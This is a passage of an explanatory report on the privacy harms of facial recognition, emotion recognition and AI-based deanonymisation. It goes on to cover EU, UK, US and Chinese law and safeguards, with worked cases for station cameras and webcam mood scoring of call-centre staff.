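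A larger test matched Hacker News accounts against a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles, with the confidence threshold set so that 99% of accepted matches were correct. The method identified 45.1% of the users, compared with 0.1% for an older technique. At the same level of confidence, it linked only 2.8% of Reddit accounts that discussed films in different communities. Everyone in these main tests had a true match. If most accounts have none, a larger share of the accepted matches will be wrong.

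The low cost matters more than the exact percentage. A skilled investigator could already do this work, but it might take hours per person, which protected people who weren't worth that much effort. At $1 to $4 each, an employer or government could try to unmask all 10,000 members of a support forum for $10,000 to $40,000. At the Hacker News rates, about 6,700 members would lose their anonymity and about 740 would get someone else's name. Some of those other people could lose a job over posts they never wrote.

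### When an accurate inference does the harm

A system can reveal more than a person's name. In 2021 The Pillar, a Catholic news site, obtained commercially available location records from users of the gay dating app Grindr. The records contained no names, only where each phone was and when. The site still linked one phone to a senior American priest because its locations included his home and office. He resigned. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research in which four such records were enough to single out 95% of the people in a mobile phone dataset.

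People lose control over who knows about their illness or pregnancy when it is inferred without their knowledge. Such inferences are also hard to dispute when they are wrong, and a chance to correct errors doesn't help when they are right. A customer can correct a wrong address with an electricity bill, but disputing a 70% chance of depression might mean handing over medical records that reveal more than the original score did.

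Better accuracy can shift the harm from one group to another. In a hypothetical example, an insurer has 10,000 customers, 500 of whom have an illness they have not disclosed.

| | First version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ill customers found | 60% | 90% |
| Share of healthy customers wrongly flagged | 5% | 1% |
| Healthy customers wrongly flagged | 475 | 95 |
| Ill customers exposed | 300 | 450 |

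The second version is much better by any ordinary measure, and it wrongly flags 380 fewer healthy people. But it also reveals the illnesses of another 150 people to the insurer. If a doctor ran the same software with the patients' consent, identifying those 150 people would be its main benefit.

### An emotion reader that never errs

In *Emotional privacy*, a 2026 dissertation at Leiden University, the philosopher Alexandra Prégent asks what would happen if emotion recognition worked, whereas most criticism of the technology is about its mistakes. She defines emotional privacy as people's ability to manage how easily others can read their emotions, and argues that it deserves recognition as a moral right of its own.

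One scenario in Leiden University's *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* (2026) concerns a surgeon who arrives at work during a difficult divorce. A system flags her as emotionally unstable, and her employer stops her from operating. She believes she can do the job, but to defend herself she has to talk about her marriage and a child she is worried about.

In *Technosocial risks of 'ideal' emotion recognition technologies*, Prégent (2026) points out that people often use expressions to do something, not just to show a feeling. A teacher hides frustration so that a struggling pupil won't lose heart, and a frightened parent speaks calmly to comfort a child. Someone may apologise sincerely while still irritated, because they have decided to put things right. These acts work because the other person cannot see everything they feel. If a screen showed "irritation"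 during the apology, the listener might reject it even though it was sincere. More accurate software would make this problem worse, so Prégent concludes that accuracy alone does not justify using the software and may even be a reason for restraint.

Companies that sell such systems say their products make people more open and honest with one another. Prégent accepts that the technology could help some people recognise emotions and help doctors detect neurological disorders earlier. Her argument is strongest when someone with power over the person being analysed sees the result, as in the surgeon's case, and much weaker when people use the software to understand themselves.

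A hospital has a duty to stop a surgeon who is unfit to operate. If an emotion reader predicted surgical errors, patients would have a strong claim to that protection. But even a system that detected sadness perfectly would not show that a sad surgeon operates badly. The hospital could test her fitness directly, by measuring her reaction time or watching her work in a simulator, without intruding on private matters such as a divorce.

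### Evidence for a chilling effect

Surveillance may also change what people do even when nobody has stopped or identified them. Someone who expects the police to record who attends a march may stay at home. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, and it is hard to measure because it consists of things people did not do.

Daragh Murray and colleagues (2024) interviewed people in Zimbabwe and Uganda about state surveillance. Participants described censoring themselves, avoiding certain contacts and trusting others less. Interviews are good evidence of how surveillance changes behaviour, since people can explain why they stopped doing something, but they don't measure how common these changes are. The findings may also apply less to Britain, where people have less reason to fear violence from the state.

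In a 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, 38% of Londoners aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police used live facial recognition. This is a large share, but people do not always do what they say they will, and an "event" could be a concert as well as a protest.

Other studies measured behaviour. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by 20% to 30%, depending on the comparison, after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 how widely US intelligence agencies monitored the internet. This is stronger evidence than a survey because nobody had to remember or predict their own behaviour. However, the study concerns reading at home, and other changes in the news could explain part of the drop.

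The most direct evidence about protest comes from China. Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) compared local governments' purchases of facial recognition with records of unrest. Good weather normally makes protests more likely, but this link was weaker in places whose police had bought more of the technology. The researchers concluded that facial recognition suppresses protest. Police with more cameras may also have more officers and other equipment, which could help explain the result, though the researchers tried to allow for this. Chinese protesters also risk much more than being questioned by police, so the finding may not apply in countries where the risks are lower.

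Together, these studies indicate that a chilling effect is likely where people expect punishment, but they give much weaker evidence that a camera van in London keeps people away from a lawful march. To test this, researchers could compare attendance at similar events with and without announced cameras, and ask people who had considered going why they stayed at home.

### New purposes and stolen data

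A system built for a narrow purpose often acquires others, because most of the cost is in building the database. The US immigration agency ICE has a $9.2 million contract with Clearview AI. Biometric Update reports that its purposes include investigating child exploitation and identifying people accused of attacking officers. The border agency CBP has since ordered 15 licences for staff in its intelligence units, according to FedScoop.

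Governments can also reuse photographs for new purposes. Mobile Fortify, the app that US immigration officers use on the street, draws on databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Agents have retrieved images while detaining American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants. Many travellers gave their photographs to cross a border and could not have known that they would later be used this way.

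The UK may take a similar step. The proposed law would let police search records such as passport and driving licence databases, according to *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (Webster, 2026). Webster, the government's independent biometrics commissioner, wants strict control over this access. This access would help police identify a murderer who has never been arrested, but it would also make nearly every adult a candidate in every search.

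Adding passport photos would increase the number of false matches. If the custody database covers 18 million people and passports add another 50 million, then at a false match rate of one in a billion, the share of searches for people outside the database that wrongly return a match would rise from 1.8% to 6.6%.

Large collections also attract thieves, and people whose face images are stolen cannot change their faces the way a bank can replace a stolen card number. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen the fingerprints of 5.6 million people from its personnel office. In 2019 another attack exposed about 184,000 pictures of travellers, which a contractor had copied to its own network from a border agency's face recognition trial.

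A stolen template is harder to use than a stolen password, because one supplier's templates don't work in another's software, and many systems check for a live person. But templates reveal more than suppliers sometimes suggest. Guangcan Mai and colleagues (2018) reconstructed faces from templates and tested whether facial recognition software would accept them as the original people. At a setting that accepted one stranger in 1,000, about 95% of the reconstructions matched the photograph used to make the template, and 58% matched a different photograph of the same person. Phones reduce the risk by keeping the template on the device, so a thief would have to attack each phone separately.

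### What the public accepts

People who neither wear nor operate the system can also benefit from it. Police have used face searches to identify abused children, and when they find someone wanted for violence, a victim faces one fewer threat. In a survey of 3,920 adults that the Home Office reported in 2025, about two in three supported police use of the technology, though many respondents also feared its misuse. If the sample was random, the margin of error for the level of support would be about 1.5 percentage points.

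People can support police use of facial recognition and still fear its misuse. A parent may want the police to search for a kidnapper's face but not to keep a record of who attends a mosque, so general support for "police use" doesn't show support for every use. In a 2019 survey of 4,109 adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology and society, 55% wanted the government to restrict police use, and 77% were uncomfortable with shops using the technology to track customers.

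Majority support also does not show whether a use is fair to the people who suffer most of the harm. If most wrongful stops happen to young Black men, a poll in which they are a few per cent of the sample will barely reflect their experience.

### Weighing the Croydon cameras

A deployment is necessary if it serves a legitimate purpose that the police could not achieve with a less intrusive method. It is proportionate if the benefit justifies the intrusion on everyone affected. The Metropolitan Police's pilot of fixed cameras on Croydon's high street is a good case for applying both tests because the force has published the main figures: more than 470,000 passers-by, 173 arrests and one false alert.

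The purpose is legitimate, and harm from errors was small. Even if the false alert led to a mistaken stop, one in six months would be hard to call disproportionate when the cameras helped police find dozens of people wanted for crimes. The objection therefore has to rest mainly on the system's effects when it worked correctly.

For nearly all the passers-by, the intrusion lasted only a moment, because the system deletes a person's data when it finds no match. The case for the cameras depends largely on this deletion. If the force kept every template, the cameras would record each visit a Croydon resident made to a clinic, a lawyer or a mosque on the high street, and the arrests could not justify that.

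Correct alerts affect people too. If they led to arrests at the same rate in Croydon as across London, about 200 correct matches to the watchlist in Croydon ended without an arrest. Checking that a sex offender is obeying a court order can justify an alert, but repeatedly stopping someone who has done nothing new is harder to defend. The force would have to publish the reasons for these alerts to show which kind they were.

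The case for using the cameras is weakest on necessity. Police know where some wanted people live, and visiting them at home affects one household instead of everyone on a high street. The cameras make more sense for people whom officers have tried and failed to find. But the force has no record of officer hours and no proper comparison for the fall in crime, so it cannot show that the same officers would have achieved less without the cameras.

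A shorter watchlist would make the balance easier to justify but reduce the benefit. Violence against women and girls accounted for roughly a quarter of the force's live facial recognition arrests across London. If the force had searched only for people wanted for those offences, it would have made about 43 arrests in Croydon, or one for every 11,000 passers-by instead of one for every 2,700. Many people would accept a brief scan to find a rapist but not to find someone who had missed a hearing over a stolen jacket, so a deployment can become more proportionate even as the number of scans per arrest rises.

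On this evidence, the force can justify short operations to find dangerous people whom officers could not find by other means, as long as it immediately deletes everyone else's data. It has not justified permanent cameras with a broad watchlist. To justify them, it would need to show what the cameras add to ordinary police work, and count pedestrians on days with and without them to see whether people stay away.

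Facial recognition cameras at a political march would need a much stronger justification than the same cameras on Croydon high street, even with the same accuracy and watchlist. People who avoid a march because of the cameras lose their chance to protest, which is a greater harm than the inconvenience to shoppers who avoid the high street. Police would need specific evidence that someone dangerous was likely to attend, and a reason why officers with photographs of that person would not be enough.

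## Deciding whether a use is lawful and which safeguards it needs

In the EU, a supermarket may not use cameras to track its cashiers' happiness. The same ban does not stop it from watching customers for signs of a coming robbery, as long as it keeps staff out of the analysis. Both examples come from the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, and the software could be identical in each. To find out which rules apply, a buyer can ask five questions in this order:

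1. Who uses the system? Police, employers and shops face different rules, and private individuals often face very few.
2. Where do they use it? Some bans apply only in workplaces and schools, others only in places open to the public.
3. For what purpose? A search for a missing child may be lawful where a search for a pickpocket is not.
4. On which data? Many rules cover faces, voices and movements but not written text.
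5. Is the output an identity or an inference? A name and a mood fall under different rules, even if both come from the same picture.

A product can pass all five and still not work.

### The EU's bans

The EU's AI Act applies to the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them, including foreign ones if the output is used in the EU. It does not cover national security, and it imposes no duties on people who use AI for purely personal reasons. Five of its bans are relevant here, and all have been in force since 2 February 2025. The table follows the current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

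| Banned use | Main exceptions |
|---|---|
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Supporting a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime |
| Building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the web or CCTV | None, but targeted collection falls outside the ban |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety reasons |
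| Inferring race, politics, union membership, religion or beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation from biometric data | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired datasets; categorising biometric data in law enforcement |
| Live identification in public spaces for law enforcement | Three purposes, each with strict conditions |

The ban on crime prediction depends heavily on the word "solely". According to the Commission, a judge deciding whether to detain a suspect before trial may consult a risk score based partly on age, income and social behaviour, because the judge also has evidence about the case. This could become a loophole if the judge always follows the score. A regulator can check for this by counting how often users overrule such a tool.

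The ban doesn't cover predictions about places, so an EU police force could buy software like Geolitica's, despite its poor results in Plainfield. If the force then adds the crime score of someone's street to a profile of that person, the system counts as predicting an individual's conduct, and the ban can apply.

Clearview AI's method closely fits the scraping ban's description. The ban does not cover a company that completed its database before February 2025 and has not added to it by scraping since, but the company still has to obey the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The Commission sees no legal basis for such scraping under the GDPR. It treats a search of the web for one person's face as targeted, so some face search engines can argue that the ban does not cover them. But first gathering millions of strangers' faces into an index looks much more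 like the banned practice.

The ban on inferring sensitive traits covers only a short list, which does not include age, health or personality. It therefore does not apply to age estimation or to software that rates a job applicant's conscientiousness from a photograph. The ban also covers only inferences from biometric data, so a company that infers someone's sexual orientation from Facebook likes does not break it, though the GDPR may still forbid the practice. In 2022 the EU Court of Justice ruled that information which indirectly reveals a person's sexual orientation gets the same special protection as a direct statement.

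### Smiles, moods and transcripts

Under the Commission's distinction, software that infers from a smile that a person is happy is emotion recognition, but software that only records the smile is not. A broadcaster may therefore count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera, but an employer breaks the ban if its software infers from a missing smile that a worker is unhappy with customers. The scientific evidence supports this distinction.

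Tiredness and pain are physical states, not emotions, so the ban does not cover a camera that warns a drowsy lorry driver. "Workplace" has a broad meaning that includes online work and job interviews. In education, exam software may track a student's eye movements to detect cheating but may not infer that the student is anxious.

The exceptions are narrow. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so it does not cover looking for thieves among the staff. General monitoring for stress or burnout remains banned, even if the employer means well. An employer might be able to monitor the concentration of someone who handles dangerous chemicals, but could not reuse the data to judge that person's performance.

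The largest gap in the ban is written text, because the ban covers only inferences from biometric data. These data include a person's voice and typing rhythm, but not their words. The ban therefore stops a call centre from scoring its agents' anger from their voices, but not from transcripts of the same calls. Yet El-Tawil and colleagues found that words revealed more than the voice about whether speakers felt positive or negative, so the method still open to employers may be the more revealing one.

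Lawyers also disagree about whether the ban covers inferring intentions. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring "emotions or intentions", but the ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* therefore finds it unclear whether an employer may use video calls to predict who is about to resign. The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority both read the ban as covering intentions. An employer who relies on the narrower reading takes a considerable risk, particularly if the software detects frustration to predict resignations.

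A second dispute, over what counts as biometric data, could matter even more. Under the GDPR, data are biometric only if they allow someone to identify the person. The Commission applies the AI Act's wider definition, which has no such condition, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that a recital in the Act calls for reading the term in the light of the GDPR. If a court did so, mood software that cannot tell one worker from another might escape the ban. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

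### What the EU postponed in 2026

Uses that are not banned may still count as "high-risk". This category includes many systems in employment, education, policing and biometrics, as well as emotion recognition outside work and education. Suppliers and users of these systems will have extra duties, such as assigning trained people who understand the system's limits and have the authority to stop using it.

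Those duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since 27 July, moved the date for most of the systems discussed here to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cooley. The reason was that the technical standards for checking compliance were not ready. The five bans stand unchanged. (The Omnibus also added bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or of children.)

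The law firm Cooley gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from the law firm Orrick, describes the date as applying to suppliers and users of any AI system meant for public authorities. But the Act as first adopted gave this extra time only to systems already on the market when the main duties began, so a police force buying new software should not assume it has until 2030.

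Some duties were not postponed, and since August 2026 a shop that uses emotion recognition on its customers has generally had to tell them so. The Omnibus also now allows organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as those that supply them, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to find and correct discrimination. It does not require them to test for bias, but it makes it harder to claim that privacy law prevents such tests.

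Breaking one of the AI Act's bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The best-documented enforcement comes from data protection law. The Dutch regulator fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024 for its face database. In 2022 the Hungarian regulator ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls. That order protected customers as well as staff, so data protection law reached further than the AI Act's ban does. A supplier's claim that a product is "AI Act compliant" therefore does not establish that its use is lawful under data protection law.

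### The UK's ruling and planned law

No single law governs police use of facial recognition in the UK. Police rely on their general powers and must comply with human rights, equality and data protection law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition unlawful. The force's policy left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. It had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

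London's Metropolitan Police fared better in 2026, when Shaun Thompson and Big Brother Watch challenged its facial recognition policy. The force reports that the court found the policy compatible with human rights law because its safeguards were clear, precise and effective, though this is the winning side's summary. Even under a lawful policy, a deployment can be unlawful if officers break the policy or use the technology where the benefit is too small. The ruling also doesn't automatically cover another force with looser rules.

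On 4 November 2026, the government announced that it would replace this patchwork. The plan, set out in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), includes an independent watchdog, a legal code of practice for police and a separate code for businesses. Police would have to test their technology independently for bias by age, gender and race. They could use facial recognition only where they believe wanted people could be present. This is a weak restriction in a large city, where wanted people could be almost anywhere.

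The watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules, but only "in extreme cases". According to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework for police use*, the government had asked whether some uses should need an independent body's approval beforehand. The government's announcement does not mention such approval. Not requiring it would be an important difference from the EU, where police normally need permission from a judge or an independent authority before they switch the cameras on.

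It is unclear how the law will treat software that infers emotions or intent. The Home Office consulted on whether to include such software. In its announcement and the introduction to its consultation response, it commits to a law on biometrics, facial recognition and "similar technologies", but does not specify whether that phrase covers this software. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that, under the plan, systems should be properly evaluated and based on sound science. If the law makes this binding, a fall detector could meet the requirement, but current lie detectors and emotion readers would have difficulty meeting it.

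The government has not settled who would decide what counts as sound science. This is one of seven open questions in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) by William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner. He also asks how the law will define necessity and proportionality, which safeguards Parliament will write into the law, and how the code for businesses will be enforced. Whether a safeguard is in an act or a code matters because ministers can usually change a code more easily.

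Webster expects the Police Reform Bill, which will apply to England and Wales, to set out the details. The existing rules continue until it passes, and the ICO wants data protection law to stay central afterwards. Some agencies are already writing their own rules. *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) reports that immigration officers now have rules on watchlists, accuracy thresholds and work with the police.

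### American and Chinese rules

The United States has no general federal law on facial recognition, so whether a use is lawful can depend on the city. The strongest state law is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It requires private companies to tell people in writing and get their written permission before collecting their face geometry, fingerprints or voiceprints, and to publish a schedule for deleting the data. People can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one, without proving any harm beyond the violation itself. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case.

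The Illinois law does not bind state or local police, but some other places restrict them. San Francisco banned its own departments from using facial recognition in 2019, and Portland, Oregon, went further by also banning private businesses from using it in places open to the public. Maryland allows police to run facial recognition searches only for certain crimes and forbids arrests based solely on a match. In Texas, only the attorney general can enforce the biometric law, but Meta paid the state $1.4 billion in 2024 to settle a claim over face recognition in photographs.

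Federal regulators mostly rely on general consumer law. Besides its case against Rite Aid, the FTC acted in 2024 against IntelliVision, which had advertised its face recognition software as having "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for this. The order forbids the company from making such claims without competent testing. A buyer in any country could demand evidence from such testing before signing a contract.

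The US Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors on staff and applicants, and its definition of a lie detector includes voice stress analysers and similar devices. An employer who uses software that rates honesty from a video interview could therefore break the Act, even though it predates such software.

The federal government has recently moved towards wider government use of facial recognition and fewer state rules. Since December 2025, border officers have been able to photograph all foreigners entering or leaving the country. In the same month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a company in Illinois still needs written permission to scan a customer's face.

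China's rules on face recognition took effect on 1 June 2025. An organisation must have a specific purpose and a real need to use it, and may not make it the only way to verify someone if another method would work. A block of flats, for instance, must give residents who refuse a face scan another way in. Cameras in public places must serve public security and have clear signs, and organisations that store face data on 100,000 or more people must register with the authorities. The rules concern identification, so they do not cover software that only estimates moods. They also do little to limit state surveillance.

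### Matching safeguards to failures

A legally permitted use still needs safeguards, because most of the failures described in earlier sections involved systems that somebody had approved. Each safeguard below addresses a particular failure and comes with a way to check it.

| Failure | Safeguard | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The software makes more mistakes with some groups | Independent testing at the threshold in use | Both error rates for each group, for the exact version |
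| The watchlist keeps growing | Written criteria and an expiry date for each entry | The length of every list and the reasons for entries |
| Police arrest someone who only looks like the suspect | Evidence independent of the match before any arrest | A record of that evidence in each case |
| The system builds a history of people's movements | Immediate deletion of faces that match nobody | An outside inspection of what the system stores |
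| Staff search for a neighbour or an ex-partner | A log of every search, user and reason | Regular checks by someone outside the team |
| People never learn that a system has judged them | Notice before they reach the camera or receive a score | Whether they had a practical way to avoid it |
| A wrong score costs someone money or a job | A right to challenge it | How many challenges succeed, and how long they take |

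A system has to be tested again after any change to its threshold. UK police found that a higher threshold greatly reduced bias in the national database, but then abandoned it, so a test at that setting would not have shown how their later searches performed. A contract can prevent this by requiring a new test whenever the operator lowers the threshold or installs a new version.

A log of searches is useful only if someone reads it. If one in 100 searches has no proper reason, an auditor who checks 50 random searches has about a 60% chance of finding none of the improper ones. Checking 300 reduces that chance to about 5%. The UK's national database is searched more than 25,000 times a month, so checking 300 searches is a small amount of work.

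Agencies also need to record what happens after a match. A UK parliamentary committee has asked the Home Office how it tracks arrests based on wrong identifications, and how many there have been. Without that number, a police force cannot know whether its human reviewers catch mistakes.

People need access to the evidence behind a result to challenge it. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a man accused of robbery was entitled to information about the face recognition search that had led to him, including the software's error rates. A worker who disputes a low score needs similar information, such as the recording and the reason for the score, as well as a manager who can change it.

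Human review cannot make some products safe, because a reviewer has no reliable way to check a flag such as "angry". The best safeguard for such a product is not to use its output in decisions about pay, jobs or liberty.

### Live face matching at a station

Suppose the police want permanent cameras at the entrance to a large station in an EU country. The watchlist would hold 2,000 people: 10 missing children, 90 people wanted for rape or armed robbery, and 1,900 wanted for theft or for missing court hearings. About 50,000 passengers pass each day.

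The answers to the five questions are police, a public space, finding wanted and missing people, faces, and an identity. This is live identification for law enforcement, so it is banned unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
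- finding someone suspected or convicted of an offence on a list of serious crimes, if the country punishes it with a maximum of at least four years in prison.

The missing children qualify, and so do most or all of the 90 serious suspects. Theft is not a qualifying offence, so the police would have to remove the other 1,900 names. At London's rate of one false alert per 315,000 scans, the full watchlist would produce one about every six days. If false alerts are roughly proportional to the length of the watchlist, the shorter one, a twentieth as long, would produce one about every four months.

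A search that fits the shorter list must also meet other conditions. The country must have passed a law that permits such searches, and the police must assess the effect on people's rights and register the system. A judge or an independent authority must then approve each use and limit it in time, place and people. In an emergency, the police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours, and if the application fails, they must stop and delete everything. Permanent cameras hardly fit these conditions, but a two-day search at the station for a kidnapped child fits them well when the police have a report that the kidnapper plans to travel by train.

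If the rail company ran the cameras for itself to keep out known pickpockets, the police ban would not apply. But the GDPR generally forbids companies from using biometric data to identify people without explicit consent or a specific legal basis, and 50,000 passengers cannot each give consent as they walk in. Spain's regulator fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million in 2021 for using cameras to detect people whom courts had banned from its shops.

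In England, the police could include people wanted for theft on a watchlist if their policy allowed it. Showing that the cameras are necessary would be harder. London's rail trial did not lead directly to any arrests, so a new station scheme needs better intelligence about who will pass through. The force should also test its software at its own match threshold instead of copying the Metropolitan Police's, which is typically 0.64.

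### Webcam mood scoring of staff

A company with 200 call-centre agents, many of whom work from home, wants software that watches them through their webcams and scores each agent's mood. The scores would affect their bonuses.

This is illegal in the EU because the user is an employer, the agents are at work even when they are at home, the data are biometric and the output is an emotion. The ban has no exception for consent, so it applies even if the agents agree. Calling the score an "attitude" would not make it lawful, since the Commission treats an angry attitude as an emotion. Calling the product a wellbeing tool would not make it lawful either, for the same reason that general stress monitoring is not allowed.

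The company could lawfully do several similar things:

- It could let agents use the software for private practice, provided that the results never reach the personnel department or affect their jobs.
- It could analyse customers' voices to warn an agent that a caller is angry. It would have to tell the callers, and data protection law would still apply.
- It could score transcripts instead of faces. This avoids the ban, but software that evaluates workers generally counts as high-risk, so further duties would begin in December 2027.

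The last option, switching to text, needs the most care because it solves the company's legal problem with the ban but does not show that the scores measure anything relevant to the job. The company could instead check whether agents solved the customer's problem, without guessing at anyone's feelings.

The UK has no equivalent ban. Under data protection law, the company would have to show that the monitoring is fair and necessary and that no less intrusive method would work. In 2024 the ICO ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face and fingerprint scans to record the attendance of more than 2,000 workers, partly because staff had no real alternative. The call centre's case would be weaker, because checking attendance is a clearer need than reading moods and a scan can do it accurately. An autistic agent whose expressions the software misreads could also bring a discrimination claim.

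In Illinois, the company would need each agent's written permission if the software scans the geometry of their faces. Until 2024, every scan without permission could count as a separate violation. With one scan per shift and 230 shifts a year, 200 agents could have claimed up to $46 million for a year of negligent violations. An amendment now limits each person to one recovery, which reduces the maximum to $200,000. If the agents gave permission, this law would let the company run the software however inaccurate it was. Their protection would then depend on discrimination law and on whether they could realistically refuse.
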